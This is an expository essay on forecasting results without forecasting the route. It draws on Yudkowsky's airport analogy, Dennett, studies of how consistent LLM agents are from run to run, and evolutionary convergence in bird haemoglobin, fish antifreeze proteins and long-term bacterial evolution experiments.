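# Predicting what advanced AI will achieve without predicting how

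## The difference between predicting a result and predicting how it comes about

An outcome-level forecast predicts the result a system will bring about without predicting the steps that lead to it. For example, a homeowner who hires a plumber expects the leak to stop, but usually does not know which joint the plumber will open first. Some researchers make confident claims about what very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems will achieve while admitting that they do not know how engineers will build those systems, how the systems will work inside, or what they will do at each step. That combination can look suspicious. Philosophers and evolutionary biologists have met the same problem, and much of the useful evidence comes from them.

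*Belief in Intelligence* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, gives the best-known illustration. A traveller in a distant city is offered a ride to the airport by a local friend. She does not know the streets, so she cannot tell at each junction whether the car will turn left, right or go straight on. Yet before she gets into the car, she is confident that it will reach the airport. She would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and the turns were all different.

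Most methods of prediction also give the steps that lead to the result. To predict the positions of the planets, one can write down where the large bodies are now and run a model forward, which gives every intermediate position too. Sometimes a formula makes it unnecessary to work through each step. If a coin lies heads up and someone turns it over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, because a hundred is even. The same rule also gives the answer for minute 37, which is tails. The traveller's model predicts only the end of the journey, and it does not need the starting point.

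Even a system without intelligence can produce a predictable result by unpredictable steps. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room tonight but not when the boiler will fire, since that depends on the weather. The thermostat corrects for whatever pushes the room away from the target. The friend likewise takes another street if the first one is closed.

The traveller does need to know something about the driver. As Yudkowsky points out, she must believe that her friend wants her to catch the flight, that he plans well enough to get there, and that he knows the city. She can believe all this without knowing any particular street. But if any of these beliefs is false, her forecast fails. For example, a skilled driver with a different destination in mind will use that skill to take her somewhere else.

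The philosopher Daniel Dennett had told a similar story in *True Believers* (1981). Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen. A listener who hears only her side of the call gathers that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner, and that she has asked for a bottle of wine. The listener predicts that a car will pull into the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian physicist who tracks every particle makes the same prediction, but has to calculate, among much else, the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The human listener makes the prediction without knowing about the junction. Dennett's explanation is that beliefs and desires produce patterns that absorb such disturbances, "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". The prediction could still have failed, because the collision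 could have happened.

### Method, mechanism and plan

An AI forecast can leave out at least three kinds of "how": how people build the system (the method), how the finished system works inside (the mechanism), and the series of steps it takes in the world (the plan).

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example of predicting a result without predicting the method in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose that engineers train an AI to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. Whatever technology they use, a system that scores well will predict blue, grey or the dark of night, and not plaid. Good predictors end up agreeing because their predictions are checked against the same sky. Yudkowsky and Soares add that goals do not converge in the same way, since two equally skilled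 generals can fight on opposite sides of a war. Leaving out the method is therefore fairly safe when the forecast is about accuracy, but much less safe when it depends on what the system will be trying to do.

Dennett points out that anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at where the hand is set, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Similarly, one can expect the chess program Stockfish to beat any human player without knowing how it works inside, even though its workings have almost nothing in common with a human brain. Such predictions assume that the mechanism keeps working. If the alarm clock were pumped full of liquid helium, Dennett notes, the setting of the hand would no longer help, and the forecaster would have to go back to physics.

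Plans are easiest to see in AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over several steps, such as by searching documents or sending email. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models the same 200 questions, each requiring facts from more than one text, and ran each question ten times per model. Only the randomness in how the model picks its words changed between runs. Depending on the model, ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, and two runs could reach the same answer by different searches.

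Mehta's accuracy figures do not fit the airport story, in which varied routes lead to one destination. On questions where a model followed at most two different sequences, it was right 82 to 87 percent of the time. Where it followed four or more, accuracy fell to between 41 and 65 percent. Hard questions produce both varied sequences and mistakes, which explains part of the gap, but for three of the four models a link remained after Mehta controlled for difficulty. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) likewise describes agents whose differing paths on one task end in different outcomes. An unpredictable route is therefore no evidence of a predictable result. The traveller in the airport story is confident because of what she knows about her friend.

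The two cases also differ in where the uncertainty comes from. The friend may drive the same route every morning, in which case only the passenger is uncertain about it. Mehta's agents behaved differently from run to run, so someone who had watched nine runs could still have been wrong about the tenth.

These experiments also show why evidence about one kind of "how" does not carry over to another without a reason to connect the two. Each set of ten runs used a single trained model, so the method and mechanism were fixed, but the plans still varied. Conversely, two navigation apps with entirely different code can recommend the same road.

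Much of the argument about advanced AI depends on that missing reason. Different mutations gave several high-altitude bird species haemoglobin that binds oxygen tightly. This is good evidence that more than one mechanism can do the same job, but it isn't evidence that a clever agent's success will be easy to foresee and its moves hard to foresee, because haemoglobin doesn't choose moves. The airport story has the opposite gap, because it makes a claim about plans plausible but gives no evidence about whether future engineers will keep using today's neural networks.

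In evolution, method roughly corresponds to the order in which mutations arose and spread, mechanism to the altered molecule, and plan to what the living animal does. Most of the evolutionary evidence concerns method and mechanism.

### Function, convergence and contingency

The function of a part or system is the effect that explains why natural selection kept it or why somebody built it. Binding oxygen is a function of haemoglobin, but being red is not. A function is usually narrower than the thing that performs it. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* (Jiang, Pennell and Sallan, 2026) uses the eye as its example and treats forming an image as the core function, distinct from the anatomy of the eye as a whole. Some vertebrates have a ring of bone that supports the eye. Insects and squid form images without one, and they cannot grow one because they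 do not make internal bone.

In biology, convergence usually means the independent evolution of similar traits in different lineages (Speed and Arbuckle, 2016, *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*). Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, both have streamlined bodies, and neither inherited the shape from the other. The term also applies naturally to AI systems that different teams build separately, provided that the teams did not simply copy one another.

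Lineages can share "the same feature" to different degrees, however. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design* (Polašek, 2026), which asks which biological solutions engineers can borrow, distinguishes functional, structural and mechanistic convergence. Functional convergence means only that different lineages solve the same problem, as many animals manage to stick to surfaces, and it leaves open how they do so. The convergence is structural if they also use a similar architecture, such as pads divided into fine hairs, and mechanistic if the same physical cause produces the result. Jiang and colleagues use the term "function-only convergence" for cases in which the adaptation matches but the activity of the underlying genes does not. This is the closest thing in biology to a result that one could forecast without knowing the mechanism.

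Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. The usual example is the asteroid that probably wiped out the dinosaurs and left room for mammals. Biologists use the word in more than one way. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of large-scale evolution, distinguishes chance, where the same starting state leads to different outcomes, from history, where different starting states lead to different outcomes. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* reserves the word for strong dependence on starting conditions or on later events, and treats chance separately. Learning more about the starting state can improve a forecast when the uncertainty comes from history, but not when it comes from chance.

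A process can be contingent in its details and convergent in its result, although debates about evolution often set contingency and convergence against each other. The friend's route depends on where he lives, but his arrival does not. Whether an observer reports contingency or convergence depends on how closely the observer looks.

### Grain

Grain is how finely someone describes an outcome. Suppose the drive to the airport passes twenty junctions with three choices at each. That makes about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns, and a passenger who doesn't know the city can give each one only a tiny probability. She might still be 99 percent confident of reaching the airport in time. But she would have almost no confidence in a finer description of the result, such as that the car will stop at 2:07 pm in the third bay with its front wheels turned slightly left, even though this is also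 a prediction about the result and not the route. If she describes the result more coarsely, as the car being somewhere on Earth this afternoon, she can be practically certain but has learned nothing.

Any outcome can be described more broadly or more narrowly. If description B covers every case that description A covers, then B is at least as probable as A. A forecaster can therefore always be more confident by being vaguer, which is how Dennett explains some of astrology's apparent successes. So many outcomes would count as AI "transforming society" that a forecast of it is unlikely to be wrong but also of little use. A useful forecast of an outcome has to specify, before the result is known, how broadly it defines that outcome.

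Orgogozo (2015) argues in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* that we should ask at which level evolution is predictable, rather than whether it is predictable at all. The concepts used for prediction have to be broad enough to cover many cases and precise enough to be informative. One of her examples is RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Two of its chemical letters can form more than a billion sequences thirty letters long, but these fold into only about a thousand shapes. Correctly predicting the shape therefore rules out most sequences but still leaves, on average, about a million possible.

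How many mechanisms can produce an outcome also depends on how specific the outcome is. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, each trait under selection adds an equation, and each regulatory gene (a gene that controls the activity of others) adds an unknown. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many gene settings can produce the same traits, but if the numbers are equal, at most one can. The model is deliberately simple, and the constraint loosened when the genes' effects could also evolve. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that "many routes, one result" holds equally for every result, because only one mechanism may be able to produce a finely specified result.

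Coarse outcomes can also be predictable for different reasons. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's point, from their book, that nobody can say which lottery numbers will come up, but anybody can say that a given ticket will lose. The loss is predictable because almost every possible draw produces it. Almost every random sequence of turns would miss the airport, however, so a driver's arrival there is predictable only because the driver is steering towards it. A forecaster who reasons about AI as in the lottery case needs to show that most possibilities lead to the predicted result, while one who reasons as in the airport case needs to show that the system has that result as its goal, or as a step towards its goal, and is able to achieve it.

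Software engineers who test agents already find that predictability depends on the level of detail. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models, since superseded, repeat 19 office-style tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. On scales from 0 to 1, consistency between runs was 0.87 for the order of the tools and 0.69 for the details passed to them. The wording of the final reply was identical in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons. The scales measure somewhat different things, so the exact gaps mean little, but consistency fell as the detail got finer, as one would expect. More surprisingly, variation in the details passed to the tools had no clear relation to success, so there were many ways to do the job at that level. An unusual order of tools, however, was often wrong. The half of cases with the less consistent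 order succeeded 61 percent of the time, against 90 percent for the rest.

### Why planners care

People who deploy agents already face this problem. A test that expects a particular sentence will fail a correct answer that is worded differently, and an agent that repeats a task may, as Yagubyan warns, send the same email twice. The problem is harder for people who plan for more capable systems, because they must prepare before anyone can observe what those systems do. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) described predicting AI as difficult and, according to some analysts, vital.

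A detailed story is the natural way to prepare, but each uncertain step makes the story less likely to come true. If ten steps each have an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance that all of them happen is about 11 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this about their own extinction scenario in *Resources for Part II*, another page of the supplement, and say that they do not offer it as a prediction. They argue that an outcome can be more predictable than the path to it, because many paths lead there. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths to it, including those nobody has thought of, and that sum can be large or small even when each path is improbable. A planner who cannot list the paths therefore needs an independent reason to believe that their combined probability is high.

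## How different species evolve the same function by different means

Biologists had good reason to expect that birds living high in the mountains would have evolved haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly. They could predict this without knowing which mutations were responsible, and then check which ones were. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, has to pick up oxygen in the lungs and release it in the muscles and other tissues. Tight binding helps with the pick-up but hinders the release. At low altitude, the blood leaves the lungs nearly full of oxygen either way, so a bird does better with looser binding. *Andean Hummingbirds Reveal Distinct Evolutionary Pathways to High-Altitude Adaptation* (McGrath, 2019) reports that there is 40 percent less oxygen above 4,000 metres than at sea level. In very thin air, the blood may leave the lungs well short of full,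 and tighter binding then adds more oxygen in the lungs than it holds back from the tissues.

Biologists measure how tightly haemoglobin binds oxygen by P50, the oxygen pressure at which it is half full. A lower P50 means tighter binding. *Repeated elevational transitions in hemoglobin function during the evolution of Andean hummingbirds* (Projecto-Garcia, Natarajan and colleagues, 2013) reports a P50 of 32.0 torr (a unit of pressure) in the speckled hummingbird, a lowland species, and 20.2 torr in the Andean hillstar, a high-altitude specialist. A common approximation gives the filled share at oxygen pressure p as pⁿ / (pⁿ + P50ⁿ), where n reflects how much each bound oxygen molecule helps the next one bind. With n = 2, which is close to the measured values, the two haemoglobins would be 91 and 96 percent full at 100 torr, and 61 and 80 percent full at 40 torr, so the hillstar's advantage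 grows as oxygen runs short.

### The comparison of 28 pairs

The biologist Jay Storz and his colleagues tested the prediction on 28 pairs of bird populations. Each pair had one highland and one lowland population, from either the same species or two related ones. The pairs did not overlap on the family tree, so each one counted as a separate trial. The team chose the birds by altitude, not by their haemoglobin, so pairs that did not fit the prediction counted against it.

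The team purified the haemoglobin and measured P50 with and without chloride and a phosphate compound. Red blood cells contain similar substances, which make haemoglobin bind oxygen less tightly, so the measurements with both added come closest to conditions in a living bird. In 22 of the 28 pairs, the highland bird's main haemoglobin bound oxygen significantly more tightly. If altitude made no difference, a pattern this strong would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Most birds also make a second, less abundant haemoglobin, which bound oxygen significantly more tightly in the highland bird in 15 of the 20 pairs the team could compare.

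The prediction was good but not certain, since six of the 28 pairs showed no significant increase in the main haemoglobin. It also concerns only birds that have managed to settle in the mountains, so the pairs cannot show how often lowland birds moved uphill and died out before their haemoglobin changed.

The team then looked for the mutations responsible. Each haemoglobin molecule has two alpha chains and two beta chains, and each chain is a string of amino acids numbered from one end. At many positions, the same amino acid replacement had appeared in more than one lineage. But when the team measured natural and engineered versions of the protein, they found that these repeated replacements had helped tighten oxygen binding at only four positions, 83, 86, 94 and 116 of the beta chain.

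Species that adapted separately to altitude have fewer haemoglobin mutations in common than Max Perutz, the molecular biologist who worked out the protein's structure, expected. In 1983 he predicted that haemoglobin usually adapts through "a few replacements at key positions". He meant the positions next to the iron-containing group that holds the oxygen, those where the chains touch, and those where regulating substances such as phosphates attach. If he was right, these species should often have the same mutations. Positions 94 and 116 do fit his description, but in most of the lineages the tighter oxygen binding came from mutations that no other lineage shared, or from shared mutations outside the key positions.

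The birds were still predictable at a level between the function and the individual amino acids. Haemoglobin can hold more oxygen inside a red blood cell either because it binds oxygen more tightly on its own or because chloride and phosphates weaken that binding less. In the birds, almost all of the increase came from haemoglobin that binds more tightly on its own, whereas in some highland mammals the haemoglobin's response to these substances has changed.

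Highland birds did not consistently make more of their second haemoglobin, although it binds oxygen more tightly than the main one. Making more of it would have raised the blood's oxygen affinity without any change to the protein. A forecaster who expected evolution to take this apparently easy route would have correctly predicted the higher affinity but got the mechanism wrong.

### Why the mutations differed

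One reason species evolve the same function by different means is that many different mutations can produce it. Haemoglobin switches between a shape that binds oxygen loosely and one that binds it tightly, so a mutation can raise its overall affinity by destabilising the first or stabilising the second. *Convergent Evolution of Hemoglobin Function in High-Altitude Andean Waterfowl Involves Limited Parallelism* (Natarajan, Projecto-Garcia and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of each. In highland cinnamon teal, a single replacement at position 9 of the alpha chain is associated with a 22 percent lower P50, the oxygen pressure at which haemoglobin is half saturated. A structural model suggests that the replacement removes a bond that stabilises the loose-binding shape. In yellow-billed pintails, a replacement at position 116 of the beta chain appears to add bonds that stabilise the tight-binding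 shape. Biologists call this a many-to-one mapping from gene sequence to function.

The other cause is epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are already present. Storz's team suspected it because of which species had the useful mutations at position 83. Several highland hummingbirds had the amino acid serine there, and so did one distantly related bird, the black-throated flowerpiercer. Other highland birds might have lacked it by chance, or because it would not have worked in their haemoglobin.

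To find out, the team rebuilt the haemoglobin of birds that died out long ago. None of their blood survives, but biologists can place the protein sequences of living species on a family tree and infer which ancestral sequence best accounts for them. They make a gene that encodes this sequence and put it into bacteria, which produce the protein. They can then add a single mutation and measure how P50 changes.

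Serine at position 83 of haemoglobin raised the protein's affinity for oxygen in the common ancestor of hummingbirds and in the common ancestor of the flowerpiercer and its lowland relative. It had no detectable effect when researchers put it into two much older haemoglobins, one from the ancestor of all living birds and one from the ancestor of Neoaves, the group that contains most living bird species.

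After roughly 100 million years of change, the hummingbird and flowerpiercer ancestors differed from the ancestor of all birds at 18 and 32 positions. Some of those differences must have made a mutation at position 83 useful, though they need not have been useful themselves when they arose. Storz, in *Compensatory mutations and epistasis for protein function*, describes how a mutation with no benefit of its own can make possible a later one that changes the function. The same mutation can therefore help one species but not another, even though both live in the same thin air.

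The bar-headed goose, which migrates across the Himalayas, shows why a mutation should be tested in the protein where it arose. Perutz predicted that a replacement at position 119 of the alpha chain was mainly responsible for the species' tight-binding haemoglobin. Earlier researchers confirmed the effect in human haemoglobin, but the mutation arose in goose haemoglobin, where its effect might differ. In *Molecular basis of hemoglobin adaptation in the high-flying bar-headed goose*, Natarajan, Jendroszek and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the haemoglobin of the ancestor that the goose shares with its lowland relatives, and tested all three of the goose's mutations in every combination.

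Each mutation tightened the binding when the team added it alone to the ancestral protein. The one at position 119 lowered P50 by 18 percent, against 14 and 7 percent for the other two (all measured without chloride or phosphate). Its effect was also significant whichever mutations came before it, while the other two had a significant effect only if they came first. Perutz was therefore largely right about this goose, although his general rule did not hold for most of the 28 pairs. Detailed knowledge of one protein can sometimes help predict the mechanism.

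It is less clear how long such knowledge stays useful as species diverge. *Epistasis and evolution* discusses experiments on hormone receptors in which the effects of mutations became less predictable as the proteins changed over 700 million years. But *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* reports that some interactions between mutations in a bacterial enzyme have left traces even in distant relatives. If haemoglobin behaves like that enzyme, measurements in one species would help predict which mutations can work in another.

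### When the mechanism repeats too

Hummingbirds are the main exception among the highland birds. Projecto-Garcia and colleagues compared ten species and traced most of the differences in oxygen affinity to two positions in hemoglobin's beta chain, 13 and 83. The lowland species with the loosest binding all had glycine at both positions. The highland species had serine at position 83 or at both. After sequencing the gene in 63 species, the team estimated that these two positions had changed at least 17 times. The changes went in both directions, because some lineages moved back down the mountains and lost the tighter binding.

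The two positions also interact. Serine at either position raises the ancestral protein's affinity for oxygen, but adding it at the other position as well lowers the affinity somewhat, though not to the ancestral level. Still, a species' maximum altitude was strongly associated with its amino acids at the two positions, so someone who knew only how high a hummingbird species lived could make a fair guess at its mutations.

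Other mutations could also have made a hummingbird's haemoglobin bind oxygen more tightly, but many would have had harmful side effects. Projecto-Garcia and colleagues point out that changes right beside the oxygen-binding site often make the protein unstable or cause its iron to oxidise, which stops it from carrying oxygen. Changes further away, such as those at positions 13 and 83, can adjust the affinity with fewer side effects. Close relatives also start from almost the same protein, so a mutation with few side effects in one probably has few in the others. Some hummingbirds may even have inherited the same old variant instead of acquiring it through separate mutations.

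Ducks and geese followed the more general pattern. In six of the eight Andean pairs that Natarajan and colleagues studied, the highland bird had evolved tighter binding, but only one effective replacement had clearly arisen twice. It was at position 94 of the beta chain, in the crested duck and the Puna teal, and in both cases P50 differed by a factor of 1.5 between the highland and lowland birds. Yellow-billed pintails and speckled teal also shared effective replacements, but one species had acquired the gene from the other by interbreeding.

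A mutation can also recur in several species without being adaptive. Four of the highland waterfowl had the same replacement at position 77 of the alpha chain. The haemoglobins of highland and lowland torrent ducks differ only at that position, and they bind oxygen equally well. The replacement probably recurs because it lies at a kind of DNA site that mutates about ten times as often as others.

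The 28 pairs also included hummingbirds and waterfowl, so these detailed studies mostly explain the broad pattern and add little independent confirmation of it. Storz's team looked for that confirmation on the Qinghai–Tibet Plateau, where highland tits had also evolved tighter-binding haemoglobin than their lowland relatives. Different species had again seldom done it by the same replacements, although the team confirmed two cases where they had. Storz summed up the results from both regions in *High-altitude birds evolve similar traits via different mutations* (2018), concluding that "many possible changes" can produce the same function. *Parallel genomic responses to historical climate change and high elevation* reports a similar result for the whole genomes of East Asian tits. No particular gene stood out repeatedly, but the regions that differed most between highland and lowland birds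 were rich in genes for oxygen transport or heat production.

Mechanisms are easier to predict when only a few can produce a given function. Opsins, the light-sensitive proteins of the eye, often evolve sensitivity to a new colour through the same amino acid replacements in different species, probably because changes at only a few positions can retune them. *The genetic foundations of convergent traits* (Allard and Kumar, 2026) gives resistance to tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, as another example. The poison attaches to particular amino acids in the proteins that carry nerve and muscle signals, and many species have evolved resistance through identical replacements. Allard and Kumar suggest that very finely tuned functions generally have fewer molecular solutions, but they say this hypothesis still needs testing.

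When only a few mutations can produce a function, even distantly related species can end up with the same one. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) mentions a single mutation that affected pigmentation in both beach mice and mammoths. At the other extreme, it cites C4 photosynthesis, a more efficient way for plants to capture carbon, which has evolved at least 61 times, with different enzymes, chemical pathways and leaf structures.

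### An illustration with numbers

A result can be much more predictable than the route to it. Suppose that each highland lineage has a 79 percent chance of evolving tighter binding, which matches the 22 pairs out of 28. Suppose also that any of 20 equally likely mutations could produce it, and that the lineages evolve independently. The number 20 is made up for illustration.

The probability that two lineages both reach the function is then 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62 percent. If both reach it, the chance that they used the same mutation is only 1 in 20, or 5 percent. A forecaster who predicted that both would evolve tighter binding by the same mutation would therefore be right about 3 percent of the time.

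Real routes are probably not equally likely. The chance that two successful lineages took the same route is the sum of the squares of the routes' probabilities. If one mutation accounts for half of all successes and the other 19 share the rest equally, that chance is 26 percent, compared with 5 percent when all 20 are equally likely. The chance that both lineages succeed remains 62 percent.

Evolution appears to favour some routes because the mutations they require arise more often. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* analyses repeated mutations in ten cases of natural adaptation. It focuses on transitions, a type of DNA change that tends to occur more readily than the alternatives. The ratio of transitions to other changes was 2.7 times what it would have been without bias. A forecaster who knows which mutations arise most often can therefore predict the route better than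 the number of possible routes would suggest.

### Antifreeze in fish

Haemoglobin was already carrying oxygen before any of these birds reached the mountains, so each lineage only had to adjust it. Fish in icy seawater have evolved a function that most fish lack. Their antifreeze proteins bind to ice crystals in the body and stop them from growing. Graham, Hobbs and colleagues (2013), in *Helical Antifreeze Proteins Have Independently Evolved in Fishes on Four Occasions*, note that some of these proteins are completely different in sequence and structure, even among fish of the same order.

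Antifreeze proteins also came from different sources. According to *The Spruce Budworm Genome*, one type developed from a sugar-binding protein and another from an enzyme that could already bind ice weakly. Graham, Gauthier and Davies (2022), in *Origin of an antifreeze protein gene in response to Cenozoic climate change*, traced the flounder's antifreeze to an antiviral gene. *The Origins and Functions of De Novo Genes* reports that the northern cod's antifreeze gene arose from scratch about 3 million years ago, rather than from the gene for an existing protein.

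Some fish that evolved antifreeze separately converged on almost the same molecule, while others converged only on the function. In both Antarctic notothenioid fish and northern cod, the antifreeze is a string of three amino acids, repeated many times, with sugars attached. Another type, a simple spiral-shaped protein, evolved four times.

Some of the similarity between fish antifreezes comes from shared genes, as with the pintails and teal. Graham, Lougheed and colleagues found in *Lateral Transfer of a Lectin-Like Antifreeze Protein Gene in Fishes* (2008) that the versions in herring, smelt and sea ravens share up to 85 percent of their amino acid sequence, too much for separate origins to explain. They concluded that the gene had passed between species. Allard and Kumar, however, list the antifreeze of herring and sea ravens among the independent origins.

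The antifreeze cases show that species can evolve the same function in varied ways, but they are weaker evidence than the bird study of how predictable the result is. A list of fish that have antifreeze leaves out the lineages that met freezing water and never evolved it, but Storz's team could count the highland birds whose haemoglobin had not changed as expected.

### Telling a shared cause from a coincidence

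Most searches for shared mutations compare genomes without the laboratory tests that the bird researchers carried out, so coincidences are a serious problem. *Detecting adaptive convergent amino acid evolution* explains that some matches will occur by chance because there are only 20 amino acids. Allard and Kumar describe a search in echolocating mammals that reported signs of shared evolution at more than 200 places in the genome. Other researchers then found similar levels of apparent convergence when they grouped echolocating bats with cows, which do not echolocate.

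Allard and Kumar also suspect that journals are more likely to publish cases where researchers found a shared genetic cause, which would make such causes seem more common than they are. They consider it uncertain how often similar traits have a similar genetic basis at any level.

Whether species have evolved the same function by different means depends partly on what counts as similar. Allard and Kumar distinguish among identical replacements, different changes in the same gene, and changes in gene regulation or in different genes of one pathway. If shared pathways and gene families count as similar, they think truly unique solutions are unlikely. For example, the haemoglobin changes in the crested duck and the Andean hillstar are at different positions, but all are in the beta chain.

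## What repeats when evolution is run again

The birds and fish were natural experiments, in which lineages happened to meet similar conditions. Biologists can also set up many copies of one population, let them evolve side by side and count how many reach a given result. They call this replaying the tape of life, after a thought experiment in palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 book *Wonderful Life*.

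Gould asked his readers to imagine rewinding history to the seas of about 500 million years ago and letting life evolve again. Fossils from the Burgess Shale, in Canada, show the animals of that time. Gould thought their body plans were more varied than those of all living animals, and he saw no obvious superiority in the ones that survived. He expected each replay to produce a living world that made sense but looked nothing like ours, and he doubted anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again.

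Gould thought that natural selection keeps evolution within broad channels, while chance events determine what happens inside them, as Blount (2011) explains in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*.

Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist who had helped to reinterpret the same fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. Blount quotes him as writing that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His evidence is convergence. *Life's Solution* (Conway Morris, 2024), the summary of a lecture, gives the example of carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that combines carbon dioxide with water. It has evolved at least five times, and he expects to find it wherever there is carbon-based life. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, recall his comparison of evolution to a drop of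 water, which runs downhill by the easiest path and always ends up in the ocean.

Part of this disagreement is about how specifically an outcome is described. *Homo sapiens* is a much more specific outcome than an enzyme that handles carbon dioxide, so both men could be right about their own examples. But they also disagree about some outcomes that are similarly specific. Gould thought human intelligence was a glorious accident, and Conway Morris rejects that idea.

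Bacteria breed fast enough for researchers to rerun evolution on a small scale in a laboratory. Both sides can accept such experiments as relevant. Conway Morris himself, in the 2010 paper *Evolution*, treated bacteria as the best available approximation to rerunning evolution.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. They started identical except for a harmless genetic marker in half of them. Each population lives in its own flask, with a little glucose for food. Every day a researcher moves 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. The team freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive the bacteria later. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

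To measure fitness, the team lets evolved bacteria compete with the ancestor in the same flask and compares how fast they multiply. At a fitness of 1.5, the evolved bacteria double three times while the ancestor doubles twice.

All twelve populations became much fitter and evolved faster growth and larger cells. They all lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that the flasks do not contain. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) adds that many of the same genes changed in several populations, but rarely at the same letter of DNA. Each population now has its own collection of mutations, and half of the populations mutate much faster than the ancestor did.

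In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues tested whether a simple curve could describe the rise in fitness. They compared two formulas for w, the fitness after t generations relative to the ancestor. One was a hyperbola, w = 1 + at / (t + b), which levels off at 1 + a. The other was a power law, w = (ct + 1)ᵈ, which rises more and more slowly but without limit. The constants are fitted to the data.

When the team fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola underestimated fitness over the next 30,000, while the power law came close to the measured values. Lenski's laboratory later made more than 1,100 new measurements to extend the test by another 10,000 generations, and the power law again did better.

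This is a successful long-term forecast of an outcome. The curve contains nothing about genes, and nobody needed to know which mutations would come next. On the experiment's website, The LTEE, the team suggests that the similarity of the fitness paths is perhaps not too surprising, because fitness combines the effects of all the underlying changes. But small, real differences in fitness remained between the populations, partly because some mutated faster than others.

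Fitness was less useful for predicting which bacteria would win within a flask. In one of the twelve populations, a lineage that was clearly less fit early on eventually drove out a fitter one. Blount and colleagues describe how researchers revived early clones from both lineages and let them evolve again. Those from the winning lineage were more likely to produce new, highly beneficial mutations, because of an interaction between mutations at two places in the genome.

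### The same improvement by different mutations

Twelve populations are too few to show how many routes are available. Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues (2012) took a strain of *E. coli* that was used to 37 degrees Celsius and kept 115 populations, all descended from one founder, at 42.2 degrees for 2,000 generations. They then sequenced one clone from each population.

Every line grew better in the heat than its ancestor, with an average gain in fitness of about 42 percent. As Orgogozo recounts, the team found more than 1,000 mutations. Two lines seldom shared one. The lines overlapped more when the team compared mutated genes, and more still when it grouped genes into functional units, such as those for the parts of one molecular machine. Most lines had adapted in one of two broad ways. Some had a mutation in RNA polymerase, the machine that copies genes into RNA, and others had one in *rho*,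 a gene whose protein stops the copying.

The same 115 events can be described, from finest to coarsest, by mutation, gene, functional unit or gain in fitness. The mutations hardly repeated, but fitness rose every time.

Orgogozo's other example is a more specific problem with fewer solutions. Eight populations of yeast evolved for about 200 generations with very little sulfate, a nutrient. Of the 16 clones that researchers sequenced, 15 had extra copies of a gene for a protein that brings sulfate into the cell, and the last had changes within that gene. Even so, the copied stretch of DNA began and ended at different places in each clone.

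Blount and colleagues looked for such patterns in 51 studies of 17 species. Populations that evolved under the same conditions usually changed in similar ways. They differed more in particular traits than in overall fitness, and still more in their genes. The researchers chose the studies for variety and did not combine the results statistically, so the survey is evidence of a general tendency but not of a specific rate.

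### Starting from different pasts

Researchers study the effect of history as well as chance by letting populations evolve separately and then moving them all to the same new conditions.

Michael Travisano and colleagues reran evolution with Lenski's bacteria in 1995. They took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose instead of their usual sugar. This design separates three influences. Adaptation shifts the average of all 36 populations, history makes groups with different founders differ, and chance makes populations with the same founder differ.

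The clones began with very different fitness on maltose, because they had not been selected for growth on it. After 1,000 generations, most of those differences had gone. Cell size, which had little effect on how well the bacteria grew, still depended more on chance and history than fitness did. Selection favours faster growth whatever the starting point, and a population that begins far behind has more improvements open to it. Selection does not favour one cell size in the same way if several sizes work about equally well.

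Sergey Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2014) found a similar regularity in yeast. They began with 64 closely related founding genotypes and let several copies of each evolve. About half of the variation in final fitness was due to the founders' history, mostly because less fit founders improved faster. But the founder's genotype had no detectable effect on which mutations followed. According to *Meeting Report on Experimental Approaches to Evolution and Ecology*, Kryazhimskiy described the mutations as random draws from a pool of useful mutations common to all the founders.

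Fitness was predictable in that experiment because of a form of epistasis called diminishing returns, in which a useful mutation helps a poorly adapted cell more than a well-adapted one. A forecaster can therefore estimate how fast a founder's descendants will improve from the founder's fitness alone, without knowing which mutations it carries. Reddy and Desai (2021) show mathematically in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* that this pattern should arise whenever very many mutations interact in their effects on a trait. If they are right, the pattern does not depend on any special feature of yeast.

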